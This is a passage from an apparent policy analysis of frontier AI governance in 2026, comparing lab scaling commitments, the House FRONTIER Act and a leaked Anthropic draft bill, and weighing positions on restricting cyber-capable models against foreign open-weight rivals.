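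In these commitments, "highly capable" refers to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so the commitments do not determine who may use Mythos 5. Even without any Chinese model, a similar rule for hacking would have ended within weeks in the spring, when GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic said it made the change because if a careful lab stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the new policy on the grounds that earlier versions had always let Anthropic drop key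 commitments if rivals did not hold to similar ones. The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about such limits to promises a company would not keep, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google's wording is even looser. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. That lets Google decline to adopt a safeguard without showing that a rival has released anything dangerous.

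All three companies therefore keep some freedom to do less if their rivals do less. None of the clauses requires an outside body to confirm that a rival has caught up or to identify the task on which it has.

### The bills in Congress

The main AI bill before Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Trahan cited Mythos's cyber abilities as a reason for supporting the preceding draft.

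In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both texts cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The table compares them. Its information on the Anthropic draft comes from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

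| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a license from the Commerce Department and must show independence from the industry | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary can issue an order, which a court can review later | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which decides "without deference" to it |
| Changing the rules | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
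| State law | Overrides state rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary government action is understandable after June, and a court hearing would have let it argue that Kimi K2.7 could already do what Fable 5 had done. But a hearing takes time, and the draft permits a block only when the danger is imminent.

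Anthropic said the wording on state law in its draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also wrote that some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were not yet ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that it misses the central objection to the draft. A separate Senate effort had already stalled over a similar issue. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic opposed giving Commerce a continuing power to block models.

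Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill appears to have a clause on foreign capability. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists none for the FRONTIER Act, and neither Stanciuc nor Hashim reports one in Anthropic's draft.

The capabilities of foreign models could still matter indirectly under the FRONTIER Act. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". A lab could argue that anything Kimi K3.1 Pro can do is publicly available. The bill partly blocks that argument because it excludes publicly accessible information only if the information also comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A court would have to decide whether carrying out an intrusion counts as information. Parity with foreign models would not matter under another part of the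 definition, which covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, regardless of what is publicly available.

The bill's emergency orders come closer to a rule that adjusts to foreign capability. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order 90. Commerce can renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order must state what would end it, and it can cover particular users or uses instead of the whole model. Commerce could therefore write an order that ends for a named task when CAISI finds an open-weight model that does the task as well as the restricted model.

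The timing would also have fit the events of 2026. A provisional order and the final order that follows it last up to 135 days in total. If Commerce had issued a provisional order for Mythos 5 on the model's release date, the first renewal decision would have come two days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. But officials would have had to decide without AISI's results, which were still more than six weeks away.

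The threshold for coverage is a more serious problem. The bill applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and Commerce may raise that number but not lower it. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a lab could match a model at the threshold a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The bill would then miss some of the newest models, which a rolling limit is supposed to catch.

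The emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a covered model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some repeats of the June order, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of export control law. Officials might still avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

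An order under the bill would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly act with them, so it would have little effect on a Chinese lab distilling the model from abroad. An order against a Chinese developer could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the override in the July bill has no end date. If federal rules fall behind the technology, states could not fill the gap in the areas the bill covers, and no expiration date would force Congress to reconsider the override.

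### The main policy positions

Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing is that a lab should restrict a dangerous model while defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. The best argument against this is that open-source projects patch slowly. Supporters can reply that companies with paid engineers did much better, so open-source repairs should be paid for too. IAPS suggests copying a German program that pays researchers to find flaws in open-source software and maintainers to fix them. It also wants a separate version of Glasswing for the equipment that runs power grids and water plants. The supporters' reply is convincing where money is the obstacle, but less so for a hospital that can't take its machines offline to patch them.

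Others would lift limits on anything that rivals already offer. Z.ai used a version of this argument to promote GLM-5.3, and Anthropic used one against the June order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also criticized the order, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" controls would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. An open-source security researcher told Axios that restricting American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to see what was coming.

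Under this position, the least careful lab in the world would set everyone's standard, and each release without safeguards would justify the next. Defenders can answer that a safeguard that no longer serves its purpose mainly burdens honest users, as Hugging Face found in July. But the safeguard may still stop casual attackers who would not bother to set up a Chinese model. The position is therefore strongest when it covers one well-tested task and leaves the lab free to monitor and ban users.

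A third group wants to lengthen China's lag. IAPS, Anthropic and the House committees favor strong controls on chips, and Anthropic and the committees also want action against distillation. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and data it needs to compete at the frontier.

Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed within months of American ones, and lengthening the lag through chip controls gets harder as it grows. Under the earlier rough formula for computing power and lag, doubling a lag of five and a half months would require raising the American computing advantage from about 2.3 times to about 5.2 times. But chip controls, unlike gated access, take nothing away from American defenders, so even a few extra weeks are worth having if defenders use them to fix vulnerabilities.

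The last position is that societies should put resilience first and prepare for capabilities to spread whatever governments restrict. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes allowing open release only for models with demonstrated safety, and investing in institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. It notes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. IAPS supports chip controls and also recommends many defensive measures. One is to use government purchasing rules to demand safer software, because one fix during development can protect thousands of organizations that would otherwise each have to install a patch.

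However, rebuilding software and replacing old equipment takes years, and the next open-weight model may be only months away. A government that relied on resilience alone would leave many organizations exposed in the meantime. The best reply from supporters of resilience is that safer software remains useful whichever lab releases the next model, and that it doesn't require foreign governments to cooperate. A government can also combine resilience with a temporary restriction, which can protect the organizations closest to finishing their repairs.
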